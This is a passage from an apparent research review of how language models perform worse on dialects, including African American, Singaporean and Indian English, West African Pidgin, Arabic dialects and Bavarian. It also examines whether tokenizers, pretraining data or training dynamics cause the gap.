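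| Variety | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE (accuracy) | 87.7% | 97.7% | 71.5% |
| Chicano English | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Appalachian English | −1.3 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Southern English | −1.8 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| AAE | −1.8 | −0.7 | −1.8 |
| Indian English | −2.3 | −1.2 | −2.6 |
| Singaporean English | −3.1 | −1.6 | −2.8 |

These losses are much smaller than the reduction of "up to 20%" in the study's summary. That figure counts only questions that a model had answered correctly in SAE, and it comes from Gemma-2B, which guesses a lot on MMLU. Over all questions, the largest loss was 5.6 points, for Mistral 7B on BoolQ in Singaporean English. The order of the varieties partly reflects how many questions the rules changed, which was 39% of the BoolQ questions for Chicano English and nearly all of them for Singaporean English.

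To isolate a feature, Pan and colleagues applied only one rule, using it wherever the grammar allowed instead of at its usual frequency. They kept only the questions that this rule could change, and compared the model's answers with and without the change.

One BoolQ question is "is there a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid". The rule for existential "it" changes only "there" to "it", giving "is it a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid". GPT-4o-mini correctly answered no to the original but answered yes to the converted version. The model may have read "it" as a Standard American English pronoun referring to something already mentioned. The researchers repeated the comparison on every question with the right structure. Existential "it" did not change the answer to a SciQ question about the disease that occurs when "it is not enough hemoglobin in the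 blood".

The table gives six of the rules that caused a statistically significant loss.

| Feature | What the rule does | Loss in points | Questions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "it" | "there is" becomes "it is" | 3.1 | 1,629 |
| "Can or not" | adds this tag to a question | 3.0 | 3,759 |
| Fronting | moves a phrase to the start | 1.8 | 14,760 |
| "Y'all" | replaces "you" | 1.3 | 1,377 |
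| Missing prepositions | drops words such as "in" | 1.2 | 28,036 |
| Zero copula before a noun | drops "is" or "are" | 1.0 | 5,911 |

Pan and colleagues single out existential "it", zero copula and "y'all" because each is a regular feature of more than one variety. They first applied one of these rules alone, then added the dialect's other obligatory rules, and finally applied all its rules. Each of the three alone produced at least 45% of the loss from full conversion, and between 64% and 85% in AAE, Appalachian English and Southern English. They conclude that these three features can explain most of the loss in several dialects, and suggest that developers train models on them first.

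But those percentages apply only to questions that contain the feature. Existential "it" could occur in about 5% of the questions and "y'all" in about 4%. If the losses in the table are averages over the three models, multiplying each by the number of questions affected gives about 51 extra errors from existential "it", 57 from zero copula and 17 from "y'all", or 125 in some 32,700 questions. Full conversion to AAE caused about 470 extra errors on average. On this rough count, the three features account for about a quarter of the total AAE loss, and the rest is spread over many rules that each have a small effect. The researchers' regression is consistent with this, showing a negative effect for nearly every category of grammatical change.

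Some of the measured loss for "y'all" may also come from uses that speakers would find odd. Speakers use the word for more than one person, but the rule also puts it into questions for a single reader, such as "What should y'all use to protect your eyes from chemicals?"

Dialect features also interact. On 4,452 questions in Singaporean English, dropping prepositions lowered the score by 0.49 points, omitting the verb "be" (zero copula) by 0.34, and forming relative clauses differently by 0.38. The three together lowered it by 2.00 points, more than the 1.21 points their separate effects add up to. Fixing one feature might therefore help more in a sentence that has several than its separate effect suggests.

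Grammar is only part of what makes AAE recognisable to a model. Lin and colleagues found that the tokens that best distinguished the AAE and standard English versions of ReDial's questions were the apostrophe, "up" (from phrases such as "wrap it up"), "in", "gon" and "gotta". GPT-4o's performance tended to drop as these tokens appeared more often in a question, with a correlation of −0.32. The correlation was −0.26 for a list of twelve well-documented AAE words. Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between questions. Nobody has yet found a short list of features that predicts which questions a model will get wrong.

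### Less accurate answers and simpler explanations

A model's explanation can also change with the user's dialect. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to convert 2,850 MMLU questions and 1,333 logic questions into AAE. Their instructions covered eleven grammatical features and excluded spellings such as "dat" for "that". They then asked seven models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, to reason through both versions of each question.

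All seven models did worse in African American English (AAE) on every group of subjects. Average accuracy fell by 11 percentage points in social science, 10 in the humanities, 7 in science and mathematics, and 4 on the logic questions. GPT-4 Turbo dropped from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science but only from 63.8% to 62.0% in logic. Accuracy may have fallen more in social science and the humanities because those questions depend more on the exact wording of ordinary sentences, while formulas and numbers stay the same when a question is converted to AAE. The study doesn't test this explanation, and the conversion may simply have changed the meaning of more questions in those subjects.

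Zhou and colleagues also asked each of 100 questions ten times. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 88% in SAE and 76% in AAE. Its answers to the same question varied more between attempts in AAE, so someone who repeats a question in AAE is more likely to get conflicting answers.

The researchers measured the simplicity of the explanations with the Flesch Reading Ease score:

score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

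A higher score means easier text. All seven models' explanations scored higher when the question was in AAE, by 4.6 to 11.2 points. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 40.5 to 48.5. If sentence length stayed the same, that would be about one syllable fewer in every ten or eleven words, a noticeable but modest change in style. The formula counts syllables and doesn't measure whether an explanation has left out a step of the argument.

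Explanations for AAE questions also contained more pronouns, more words about social relationships and more words expressing positive emotion, while explanations for SAE questions contained more words expressing certainty. Zhou and colleagues consider the simpler language probably harmful. Users had not asked for it, and simpler explanations often came with less accurate answers, though the simpler language could help some readers.

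### West African Pidgin English

Most of this research concerns American varieties. In *That Ain't Right*, Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared SAE with both AAE and West African Pidgin English, which an estimated 140 million people speak. They treat Pidgin as a dialect of English, although it differs from SAE far more than AAE does. One of their Pidgin questions begins "Along wit drought, wetin na one other factor", where *wetin* means "what".

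The researchers took factual questions from SQuAD, a reading test, without the passages that normally come with them. They produced the AAE versions with an online tool and the Pidgin versions with a translation program, and a speaker reviewed both. Three people then marked the answers to 100 questions. The table shows the share each model got wrong.

| Model | SAE | AAE | Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
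| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45% | 48% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 57% | 64% |
| Grok 2 | 56% | 55% | 69% |

Coggins and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini and Grok 2 did significantly worse in Pidgin, but they found no significant loss in AAE. They ran six tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. With the Holm–Bonferroni correction, only Grok 2's result in Pidgin would remain significant. All three models still did worse in Pidgin, by 8 to 13 points, so the gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

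The AAE result is consistent with ReDial, because a test with 100 questions can easily miss a three-point gap and the conversion to AAE was light. The AAE version of the drought question reads "what else pushin' the Amazon rainforest toward a tipping point?", which few readers of SAE would struggle to understand.

The models seldom admitted that they hadn't understood. One model mistook the Pidgin exclamation "Chai" in a question about NASA for a scientist's name and answered accordingly. A misunderstanding like this is harder for a user to notice than one that leads the model to ask the user to rephrase.

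### Whether converted text exaggerates the gap

One could argue that the gap is largely a product of artificial dialect. Programs can produce sentences that no speaker would write, as happened with the rule-converted Indian English that Ziems and colleagues tested. A model that makes errors on such sentences has not failed any real user.

In the best comparison for AAE, however, Lin and colleagues found that rule conversion lowered scores less than speakers' rewrites did for four of the five models they tested on both, all but Phi-3 Mini. Rule-converted AAE therefore probably understates the effect of the AAE in ReDial, and the small losses that Pan and colleagues measured are not evidence that speakers' own wording would cause small losses.

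The objection applies more strongly to conversion by a language model. Two of the studies tested Mistral 7B on MMLU questions in AAE. Its score fell by 1.6 points when Pan and colleagues converted the questions using rules, and by 3.8 to 6.4 points, depending on the subject, when Zhou and colleagues used a language model. The studies also used different prompts and sampled answers differently, so the conversion method may not explain the whole difference.

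Altered meanings could explain some of the gap between SAE and AAE scores. When Zhou and colleagues converted their AAE questions back into SAE, 93.7% still meant the same as the originals, so the other 6.3% may have changed. If GPT-4 Turbo had answered all of those correctly in SAE and wrongly in AAE, they would account for 6.3 points of its overall MMLU gap of 10.7, leaving at least 4 points. However, this check can miss errors, as any back-translation can.

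Human rewriting can also exaggerate. ReDial's guidelines let writers add fillers to make a question sound natural, and some added many. One terse programming task became a short speech that begins "Aight, Listen" and includes the phrase "feel me?" A chatty SAE version might also have lowered scores. ReDial is still the best guide to AAE because AAE speakers chose the wording, but the gap it measures includes the effect of a more conversational style.

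### Whether stronger models and longer reasoning close the gap

Yang reran ReDial in 2026 on eight models, as part of a wider search for the causes of the gap. This version has 1,200 pairs, with duplicates removed, damaged questions repaired and many instructions reworded. Answers to planning problems must also be expressed in seconds, so the answer to the fishing problem is 4,800. The accuracies below are averages over the four tasks.

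| Model | SAE, step by step | AAE, step by step | Gap, step by step | Gap, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen-3, larger model | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
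| Gemma-3 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 | 3.3 |

All sixteen comparisons favour SAE. They are not independent, because they share the same questions, but the gap appears in every model family tested. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 lost 3.2 points in programming, 3.6 in logic, 2.0 in maths and 3.5 in planning. Its losses are spread evenly across these areas, unlike GPT-4o's in 2024.

The gaps are smaller than in the original experiment, where they averaged about 7 points with either style of prompt. Part of the decrease comes from changes in the test. Llama-3.1 70B was tested in both experiments, and its gap when answering directly fell from 6.4 to 2.9 points. Planning questions had contributed 5.5 of the original 6.4 points, but in the harder version the model got 0.9% of them right in both SAE and AAE, which left almost no room for a gap. With step-by-step reasoning, its gap changed little,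 from 4.9 to 4.4 points, so those scores are safer to compare across the two years.

On that basis, the gap for OpenAI's models narrowed and then levelled off. With step-by-step reasoning, it was 10.1 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 11.5 for GPT-4 and 4.3 for GPT-4o. For o1, which always reasons before it answers, it was 2.6 points in late 2024, and for GPT-5.5 it was 3.1 in 2026. The difference between those last two is too small to be reliable with about 1,200 questions, but they show no sign of progress. o1 made 24% more mistakes in AAE than in SAE, and GPT-5.5 made 35% more.

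A model's size within its family does not reliably predict the gap between its SAE and AAE scores. The larger Gemma and Llama models had smaller gaps than the smaller models in their families, but the larger Qwen model's average gap was almost three times that of Qwen-3 8B. Planning lowered Qwen-3 8B's average gap, because the model scored nearly 6 points higher in AAE than in SAE on that task. On the other three tasks, the two Qwen models had almost the same gap, just under 4 points.

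Asking for step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably narrow the gap either. Across the two ReDial experiments, twenty models answered both directly and step by step. With reasoning, the gap narrowed for nine of them and widened for eleven. Reasoning still helps dialect speakers a great deal because it raises accuracy in both varieties, though SAE speakers still get better answers. GPT-5.5 was more accurate in AAE with reasoning (88.0%) than in SAE without it (63.3%).

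Research on speech recognition has reached a similar result. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Metzger et al., 2026) evaluated 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and found that the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking. This is only indirect evidence about written questions, because speech recognition systems have to handle pronunciation as well as grammar.

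GPT-5.5 is the newest model in any of these experiments, and it was tested only on AAE. The studies of Indian, Singaporean and West African English used models from early 2025 or before, so they can't show whether today's strongest models still have trouble with those varieties.

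## Dialects of Arabic, German and other languages

AAE is a fairly easy dialect for a language model. Its speakers share most of their vocabulary and spelling with SAE, and English has more text online than any other language. Other dialects can be much further from their standard, and many have no agreed spelling, so the same word is spelled in several ways. A large number of speakers doesn't guarantee much text either. *One Country, 700+ Languages* (Aji, Winata and colleagues, 2022) reports that Wikipedia held more than 3 GB of Italian articles in 2021 and less than 50 MB of Javanese ones, although the two languages have similar numbers of speakers. The gap of a few points found in English may therefore be a poor estimate of the gap in Moroccan Arabic or Bavarian.

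### Early comparisons across many languages

*DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024) made the first broad comparison. It gathered existing datasets for 281 varieties and 10 tasks, from labelling parts of speech to translation, and grouped the varieties into 40 clusters of close relatives. The best-resourced variety in each cluster usually served as the reference. A variety's gap is its relative loss in performance against that reference. A cluster's gap is the unweighted average over its varieties, so a variety with ten thousand speakers counts as much as one with ten million.

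Systems trained to sort texts by topic using only English examples had an average cluster gap of 12.5%. The gap was largest for Kurdish, at 60.6%. For Norwegian it was −2.2%, meaning the systems did slightly better on the other varieties than on the reference variety.

Relative loss is unreliable when the reference score is low. In a name-recognition test, the Sorbian cluster had a gap of −1,162.7% because the reference variety scored far below its relative. This cluster pulled the average over all clusters down to −28.6%; without it, the average would have been positive. The datasets for different varieties also often came from different sources, so many of the gaps reflect differences in dataset difficulty as well as dialect. Most of the systems were small models from 2019 and 2020, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

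The translation tests used matched sentences in dialect and the standard language. Because few human translations of dialect exist, Faisal and colleagues compared a system's English translation of each dialect sentence with its translation of the standard version. This measures consistency rather than correctness. In Bengali, the Jessore dialect, one of those from which the standard language grew, did best. Swiss German did better in the north, near Germany. Norwegian did not show the same advantage for dialects close to the standard. The system treated every dialect as Nynorsk, a written standard associated with the west of the country, but did better on eastern dialects.

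Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023), in *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, looked for what predicts the size of the performance gap between dialects by comparing translation quality for 30 dialects and speech recognition for 33 with facts about each dialect and its speakers. For translation from a dialect into English, quality had a correlation of 0.69 with the similarity of the dialect's vocabulary to that of the best-performing variety, but only −0.13 with the number of speakers. From English into a dialect, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.04. Wealth did not predict performance consistently. People in richer places got slightly better translations from their dialects, but multilingual speech recognition made more errors on their speech.

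Kantharuban and colleagues did not measure how much text in each dialect the systems had been trained on, and population is a bad substitute for it, as Javanese shows. They did find that better systems could perform less equally across dialects. Two Mandarin dialects scored about the same on two translation systems but clearly differed on Google's, which was better at Mandarin overall. Adding dialect text helped unevenly. Further training on Low German improved one system's translations from Low German into English, but its translations into Low German remained poor.

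### Arabic

Children across the Arab world learn to read and write Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), but speak a regional dialect at home. Both are used in school. Mathematics textbooks, for example, are in MSA, and teachers often explain them in dialect.

For *DialectalArabicMMLU*, Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) had native or near-native speakers translate 3,135 English exam questions in 32 subjects into five Arabic dialects, with a Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) version for comparison. They tested 19 open models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and every model scored lower in every dialect than in MSA. The average score was 62.8% in English, 51.9% in MSA and 47.7% in the dialects, so scores fell more between English and MSA than between MSA and the dialects. The gap between MSA and the dialects was only slightly smaller for Jais-2-70B, a later model with 72 billion parameters,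 which scored 70.7% in MSA and 67.2% in the dialects.

*Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues, 2026) tests stronger models on 250 school problems that hired translators put into Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and five dialects. In one problem, a farmer's hens lay 252 eggs a day and he sells them at 5 dollars a dozen. The MSA version ends *kam sa-yaksib fi l-usbuʿ?*, "how much will he earn in the week?" The Moroccan version ends *shhal kayrbeh mn l-bid f kull simana?*, "how much does he earn from the eggs each week?" The two versions use different words for "how much" (*kam*, *shhal*), "earn" (*yaksib*, *kayrbeh*) and "week" (*usbuʿ*, *simana*, the latter a loan from French or Spanish). The answer to both is 735 dollars (21 dozen × 5 dollars × 7 days).

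The table compares the two studies. Word overlap is the share of all distinct words in the MSA and dialect exam questions that appear in both.

| Variety | Word overlap with MSA | Exam questions, average of 19 models | Maths, average of 11 models | Maths, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | – | 51.9% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Saudi | 0.70 | 48.2% | 61.9% | 85.6% |
| Emirati | 0.61 | 49.8% | 70.8% | 92.0% |
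| Egyptian | 0.59 | 48.9% | 66.1% | 89.2% |
| Syrian | 0.51 | 46.6% | – | – |
| Jordanian | – | – | 69.1% | 93.2% |
| Moroccan | 0.41 | 45.0% | 55.3% | 84.4% |

GPT-5.4 no longer has a general gap between MSA and dialect on these problems. It solved eight more problems in Jordanian and five more in Emirati than in MSA, differences that could be due to chance. In Moroccan it made 14 more errors than in MSA, an increase of 56%. Moroccan is also the hardest dialect in speech. According to *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a test of models that take spoken input, GPT-Audio-mini scored 88.1% in MSA and 33.8% in Moroccan, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% in Moroccan.

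The Saudi maths scores are surprisingly low, given that Saudi shares the most vocabulary with MSA. GPT-5.4 did almost as badly in Saudi as in Moroccan, and two other strong models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen-3.6, did worse in Saudi than in Moroccan. Translation errors may explain this. In Abo Mokh and colleagues' final check, native speakers of Palestinian Arabic, a close relative of Jordanian, reviewed every variety. They corrected 49.6% of the MSA problems and 30.8% of the Jordanian ones, but only 4.0% of the Saudi ones, so either the Saudi translators were exceptionally good or the check missed mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash also scored 98% on spoken Najdi, the dialect of central Saudi Arabia, which makes it less likely that Saudi Arabic is hard in itself.

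Abo Mokh and colleagues examined wrong answers in Jordanian and Emirati Arabic by hand. The most common mistake was setting the problem up wrongly, for instance by misreading a percentage or a comparison such as "double". Some errors were in arithmetic, as when a model added 175, 140 and 280 and got 695 instead of 595. A few Emirati failures occurred when the model reasoned in Chinese. Other answers were marked wrong only because the problem was ambiguous and the model had chosen a different, reasonable reading.

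The researchers also made a version of the problems with local names, places and currencies and, except in Moroccan, Arabic-Indic digits. The average score over all models and varieties fell from 65.5% to 63.4%, but GPT-5.4's rose from 89.1% to 89.7%. Weaker models could lose much more. Jais-2-8B, for example, fell from 66.4% to 53.2% in Egyptian.

### German and its southern dialects

In South Tyrolean German, "Do you understand me?" is *Versteasch du mi?*, which has the same three words in the same order as Standard German *Verstehst du mich?* Platzgummer and colleagues report that several models answered yes to the question in South Tyrolean. However, a model could recognise this sentence from its resemblance to Standard German and still fail on one with local vocabulary.

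It is hard to check how general the ability is. South Tyrolean has no language code, so catalogues of language data list it under Bavarian. The large multilingual benchmarks that developers commonly use include neither, though smaller collections cover Bavarian. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026), a study of the dialect of Mainz, cites five earlier studies that found large gaps between standard and dialectal German.

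Bavarian differs from standard German in grammar as well as sound. *Improving Dialectal Slot and Intent Detection with Auxiliary Tasks* (2025) describes two grammatical differences that could matter to a voice assistant. Speakers usually put an article before a person's name, and they generally put the family name first, so someone who wants to call Anna Huber literally asks to call "the Huber Anna". Bavarian also has no established spelling, and people spell it according to their local pronunciation and their own habits.

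Isolated words are a stricter test of vocabulary than sentences. *Make Every Letter Count* (2025) tested how well models translate single Bavarian words into Standard German, first alone and then with an example of the word in use. The example raised accuracy by 18.3 percentage points for a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters and by 13.0 for Llama 3.3 70B, so these models evidently inferred the meaning of many words from context. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, did slightly worse with the example.

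*Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) reports that Gemma 2, when asked for Bavarian text, wrote well-formed sentences in a made-up dialect. Of the free models in the study, only EuroLLM-9B wrote natural Bavarian, with forms such as *gwunn* for Standard German *gewonnen* ("won").

The clearest figures for South Tyrolean come from speech recognition. Platzgummer and colleagues describe a 2025 project by Ducceschi and Franzini that used Whisper, a speech recognition model, to turn dialect recordings into Standard German text. Further training on South Tyrolean recordings cut Whisper's word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct text) from 56% to 12%. Because the output is Standard German, some of the original errors were probably mistakes in translation rather than in recognizing the spoken words.

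### Scarce text or distance from the standard

Performance losses vary widely between dialects of the same language. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) tested models on matched texts in six dialect groups and found the largest losses in two groups from central Vietnam. Question answering was the most broadly affected task. A dialect might be hard because models were trained on little of it, or because it is far from the standard variety that they handle well.

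Results on the Arabic exam questions suggest that a dialect's distance from Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) matters more than the amount of text available in it. Across the five dialects, word overlap with MSA has a correlation of 0.80 with the average score, though with so few dialects that could still be chance. Emirati scores slightly higher than Egyptian, although the two overlap with MSA to about the same degree and researchers have built more resources for Egyptian than for any other Arabic dialect. If the amount of text were decisive, Egyptian should be clearly ahead.

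*Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan et al., 2026) compared Cairene, the prestigious dialect that dominates Egyptian text online, with Sa'idi, Egypt's second most spoken dialect, which people seldom write. The study replaced grammatical forms in Modern Standard Arabic exam questions with forms from each dialect and, as a control, with invented forms of similar length. On 2,194 questions with two or more changes, Jais-2-8B scored 66.0% with the original forms, 64.5% with Cairene forms, 61.2% with Sa'idi forms and 55.9% with invented ones. The Sa'idi forms lowered accuracy about three times as much as the Cairene forms, and about half as much as the invented ones.

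All nine comparisons of this kind, with three small models and three benchmarks, favoured Cairene by 0.8 to 3.9 points, though some differences were not statistically significant. Eida and colleagues also report that NileChat-4B failed in Sa'idi on about 35% of the questions it had answered correctly in Cairene, but it lost about as much when they started from its correct Sa'idi answers and switched to Cairene. Most of that drop comes from guessing. The comparison also only partly controls for distance from MSA, because Eida and colleagues did not measure whether the Sa'idi forms are further from it than the Cairene ones.

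Models trained on a particular dialect give a better test, since training changes how much of the dialect a model has seen but not how far the dialect is from Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Atlas-Chat is a family of models adapted to Moroccan Arabic. On the maths problems, Atlas-Chat-9B scored 58.4% in Moroccan, higher than in Egyptian (55.2%) or Saudi (56.4%), whereas most of the other models did worst in Moroccan. Its Moroccan score was 7.6 points below its MSA score, compared with a gap of 36.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of similar size. Atlas-Chat's gap was smaller partly because it scored lower in MSA, but it also scored 19.6 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B in Moroccan.

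Kurdish shows why it matters which text a model was trained on, not just how much exists. According to Platzgummer and colleagues, Northern and Central Kurdish have similar amounts of parallel text and recorded speech. But of the two, XLM-R, one of the main models in DialectBench, supports only Northern Kurdish. In topic classification, Northern Kurdish had the highest score in its cluster, while Central Kurdish had the lowest of any variety, 19.4 out of 100. The two also use different alphabets, which may account for some of the difference.

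A dialect's distance from the standard language is a better predictor of how poorly a general model will handle it than the scarcity of its training data, because the model relies mostly on an unfamiliar dialect's resemblance to the standard. Scarcity is probably the deeper cause, though, since the Atlas-Chat and Whisper results show that training on text or speech in the dialect can remove much of the loss in performance even where the distance is large.

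### Whose dialect the tests contain

A dialect's measured distance from MSA also depends partly on how people build the test. Altakrori and colleagues told their translators to avoid exaggerating the dialect and to use MSA terms where these were natural. Abo Mokh and colleagues asked for natural translations with as little overlap with MSA as possible. A speaker could follow either instruction and produce good Moroccan, but a model would recognise less of the second version. Subject matter also affects the measured distance. An earlier study that used travel phrases placed Saudi much further from MSA, and Moroccan relatively closer, than the exam questions did. Technical questions may contain many terms that speakers of most dialects take from MSA.

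Platzgummer and colleagues argue that benchmarks mainly measure how closely a model matches the language habits of the people who made the benchmark, which may differ from how a community uses its language. In DialectalArabicMMLU, for example, reviewers found that some Emirati translations tended to use Saudi words instead of terms more common in the region, and sent them back for revision. Because its questions are translated, the test also keeps the topics of the original, including American history and foreign policy.

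Platzgummer and colleagues discuss a survey of 327 speakers of German dialects, who cared more about technology that understands dialect than technology that produces it, and more about speech than writing. For those speakers, Whisper's errors on South Tyrolean recordings reflect everyday use better than a score on written exam questions does.

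## Where in a model's making the gap arises

Models trained on Moroccan Arabic handle it better than general models do, which suggests that a dialect gap depends on a model's training text. But developers also choose a tokenizer before pretraining, and many use a reward model afterwards. Either could favour the standard variety. Yang looked for differences between Standard American English (SAE) and African American English (AAE) at each of these stages.

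The possible causes have different testable consequences. If the tokenizer causes the gap, the gap should shrink when text bypasses the tokenizer. If the cause is a shortage of AAE in the pretraining text, AAE should be harder to predict even for a base model, which has had no fine-tuning. Reward models could be responsible only if their scores favour SAE and this changes what the main model learns.

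### Splitting words into tokens

Platzgummer and colleagues give the usual reasons for thinking the tokenizer contributes to the gap. It splits dialect words into more pieces, so they take more computation to process and make inputs longer, and models already handle long inputs less reliably. Unsettled spelling adds to the problem because each spelling of a word can split differently.

The difference is small for AAE. Across seven tokenizers, Yang found that AAE tweets needed an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than their SAE versions. Token counts also don't predict which dialects are hard for models. The table compares Yang's measurements on rule-converted text with the accuracy GPT-4o-mini lost on BoolQ in Pan and colleagues' experiment, which used the same conversion program. The perplexity ratio is the dialect text's perplexity divided by that of the SAE version.

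| Variety | Length in tokens, against SAE | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | longer | 1.46 | 0.4 |
| Appalachian English | longest | 2.10 | 1.3 |
| AAE | longer | 3.13 | 1.8 |
| Indian English | shorter | 3.99 | 2.3 |
| Singaporean English | shortest | 4.92 | 3.1 |

Singaporean English takes the fewest tokens but loses the most accuracy. By contrast, ranking the five varieties by perplexity gives exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy loss, and the order is the same on Pan and colleagues' other two benchmarks. Some of that agreement probably reflects how much the rules change in each variety. Yang also observes that the token counts loosely follow the groups' incomes in the United States. A simpler explanation for Singaporean English's low token count is that the rules delete words such as "in" and "is".

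A more direct test feeds the model single characters instead of word fragments. A tokenizer's list includes single characters, so a tester can feed "building" to a model as eight separate letters without changing the model. Yang took this method from *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and used it to put the ReDial questions to nine fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. If the splitting of dialect words caused the errors, the accuracy gap should have closed. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. The models' predictions of what came next also remained less certain in AAE than in SAE in 93% of the pairs, the same share as with ordinary tokens.

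Zheng and colleagues found that character input itself lowers performance. Across 20 benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B kept 79% of its normal performance and Qwen-2.5-7B kept 91%. The researchers also found evidence that models process such input as if it contained misspellings. Yang's test therefore compares SAE and AAE when both are in an unfamiliar form. However, the benchmark figures also make the tokenizer a less likely cause of the gap. If breaking up every word lowers Llama's performance by about a fifth, seven extra tokens per hundred words should lower it very little.

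The test cannot rule out an effect during training. A model trained on "buildin'" only as several tokens may have learned less about the word than it would have from a single token, and changing the input later would not fix that. *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks* (2025) compares tokenization measures with performance on three dialect tasks in several languages, but correlations don't settle the question either. Tokenizers split words that are rare in their training text, so a variety whose words are often split is usually also rare in the model's training data.

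### How much AAE the training text contains

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to search for AAE in 12 open collections of pretraining text. It flagged between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in most of them, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages.

Even these figures are probably too high. Three AAE speakers checked a sample of the flagged documents from C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and found AAE features in fewer than half. Some of the rest were lists of search terms containing rappers' names. Of the texts with AAE features, the speakers judged 51% unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, including advertisements from companies that had borrowed the style. If these proportions hold for all the flagged documents, about one in 6,000 C4 documents contains natural AAE, although the classifier may have missed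 some.

Developers often filter training text by automatically scoring web pages and discarding those that seem toxic, badly written or not in English. Deas and colleagues ran 16 such filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to keep SAE than AAE. Most of the filters favoured transcripts of AAE conversation over song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online. They therefore suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. They could not examine the text used to train GPT-4o or Llama 3 because the companies have not released it.

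### AAE is harder to predict

A model that has seen little AAE should predict it badly, and Yang found that all nine base models had a higher loss on the AAE versions of the ReDial questions than on the SAE versions. The average difference was 0.56 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms), so the models typically gave the correct next token about 43% less probability in AAE (*e*^−0.56 ≈ 0.57). Fine-tuning and reward models can't have caused this difference, because base models are trained without either.

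Memorisation could also explain the gap, because the SAE questions come from seven published benchmarks and the AAE versions are newer. Yang also used GPT-5 Mini to correct the grammar of one set of maths questions, which could make the SAE easier to predict. But the AAE tweets also had 2.9 times the perplexity of their SAE versions, and memorised benchmarks cannot explain that result, because the tweets were originally written in AAE and then rewritten in SAE. The ratio does exaggerate the effect of AAE itself, since tidy sentences are easier to predict than tweets in any dialect.

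Loss per token can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. When Yang translated the ReDial questions into Khmer, their perplexity was 0.38 times that of the SAE versions. This is probably because tokenizers split Khmer into many small pieces that are easy to predict in sequence, rather than because Khmer is easier for these models than English. The distortion should be slight when comparing AAE with SAE, since their token counts are similar.

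### The gradient comparison

Yang uses gradients to argue that an AAE version of a familiar question is harder for models to learn from than an unrelated question in SAE. A text's gradient has one number for each of the model's parameters, showing how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss on that text. Training uses the gradient to adjust the model, so if two texts would change the model in the same way, their gradients point in the same direction.

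The comparison has five steps:

1. Compute a base model's gradient for a question in SAE, and again for the same question in AAE.
2. Compress each gradient from billions of numbers to 8,192, by a method that roughly preserves the similarities between gradients.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common.
4. Do the same for pairs of different SAE questions, to obtain a baseline.
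5. Express the difference as a *z*-score, where the spread is the standard deviation of the baseline similarities:

*z* = (average similarity of matched pairs − average similarity of unrelated pairs) / spread

The SAE and AAE versions of the same question had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two different SAE questions. The average *z*-score across all models and tasks was −2.64. Yang had expected a model that ignored dialect to have a clearly positive score, because the matched questions ask the same thing. Yang also ran the comparison on SAE questions with altered characters.

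| Compared with the SAE question | Similarity | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| A different SAE question | 0.57 | 0 |
| 5% of characters swapped | 0.50 | −1.06 |
| 5% extra characters inserted | 0.47 | −1.40 |
| 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 | −2.58 |
| AAE version | 0.35 | −2.64 |
| Random capitals | 0.34 | −2.88 |
| Alternating capitals | 0.29 | −3.36 |

Every altered version falls below the baseline, including those a reader would understand at once. Alternating capitals produce the lowest similarity, even though they change no words. Yet all the character changes lowered accuracy only slightly, so low similarity is weak evidence that a model has failed to understand a text.

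The baseline explains much of this. Yang adapted the method from Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, who drew their unrelated pairs from 1,000 varied web pages. Yang's come from ReDial, where many questions share instructions, layout and phrasing. Two of its planning problems, for instance, both list numbered steps and then state that the ordering constraints must be followed. Kazdan and colleagues treat a gradient as the sum of three parts:

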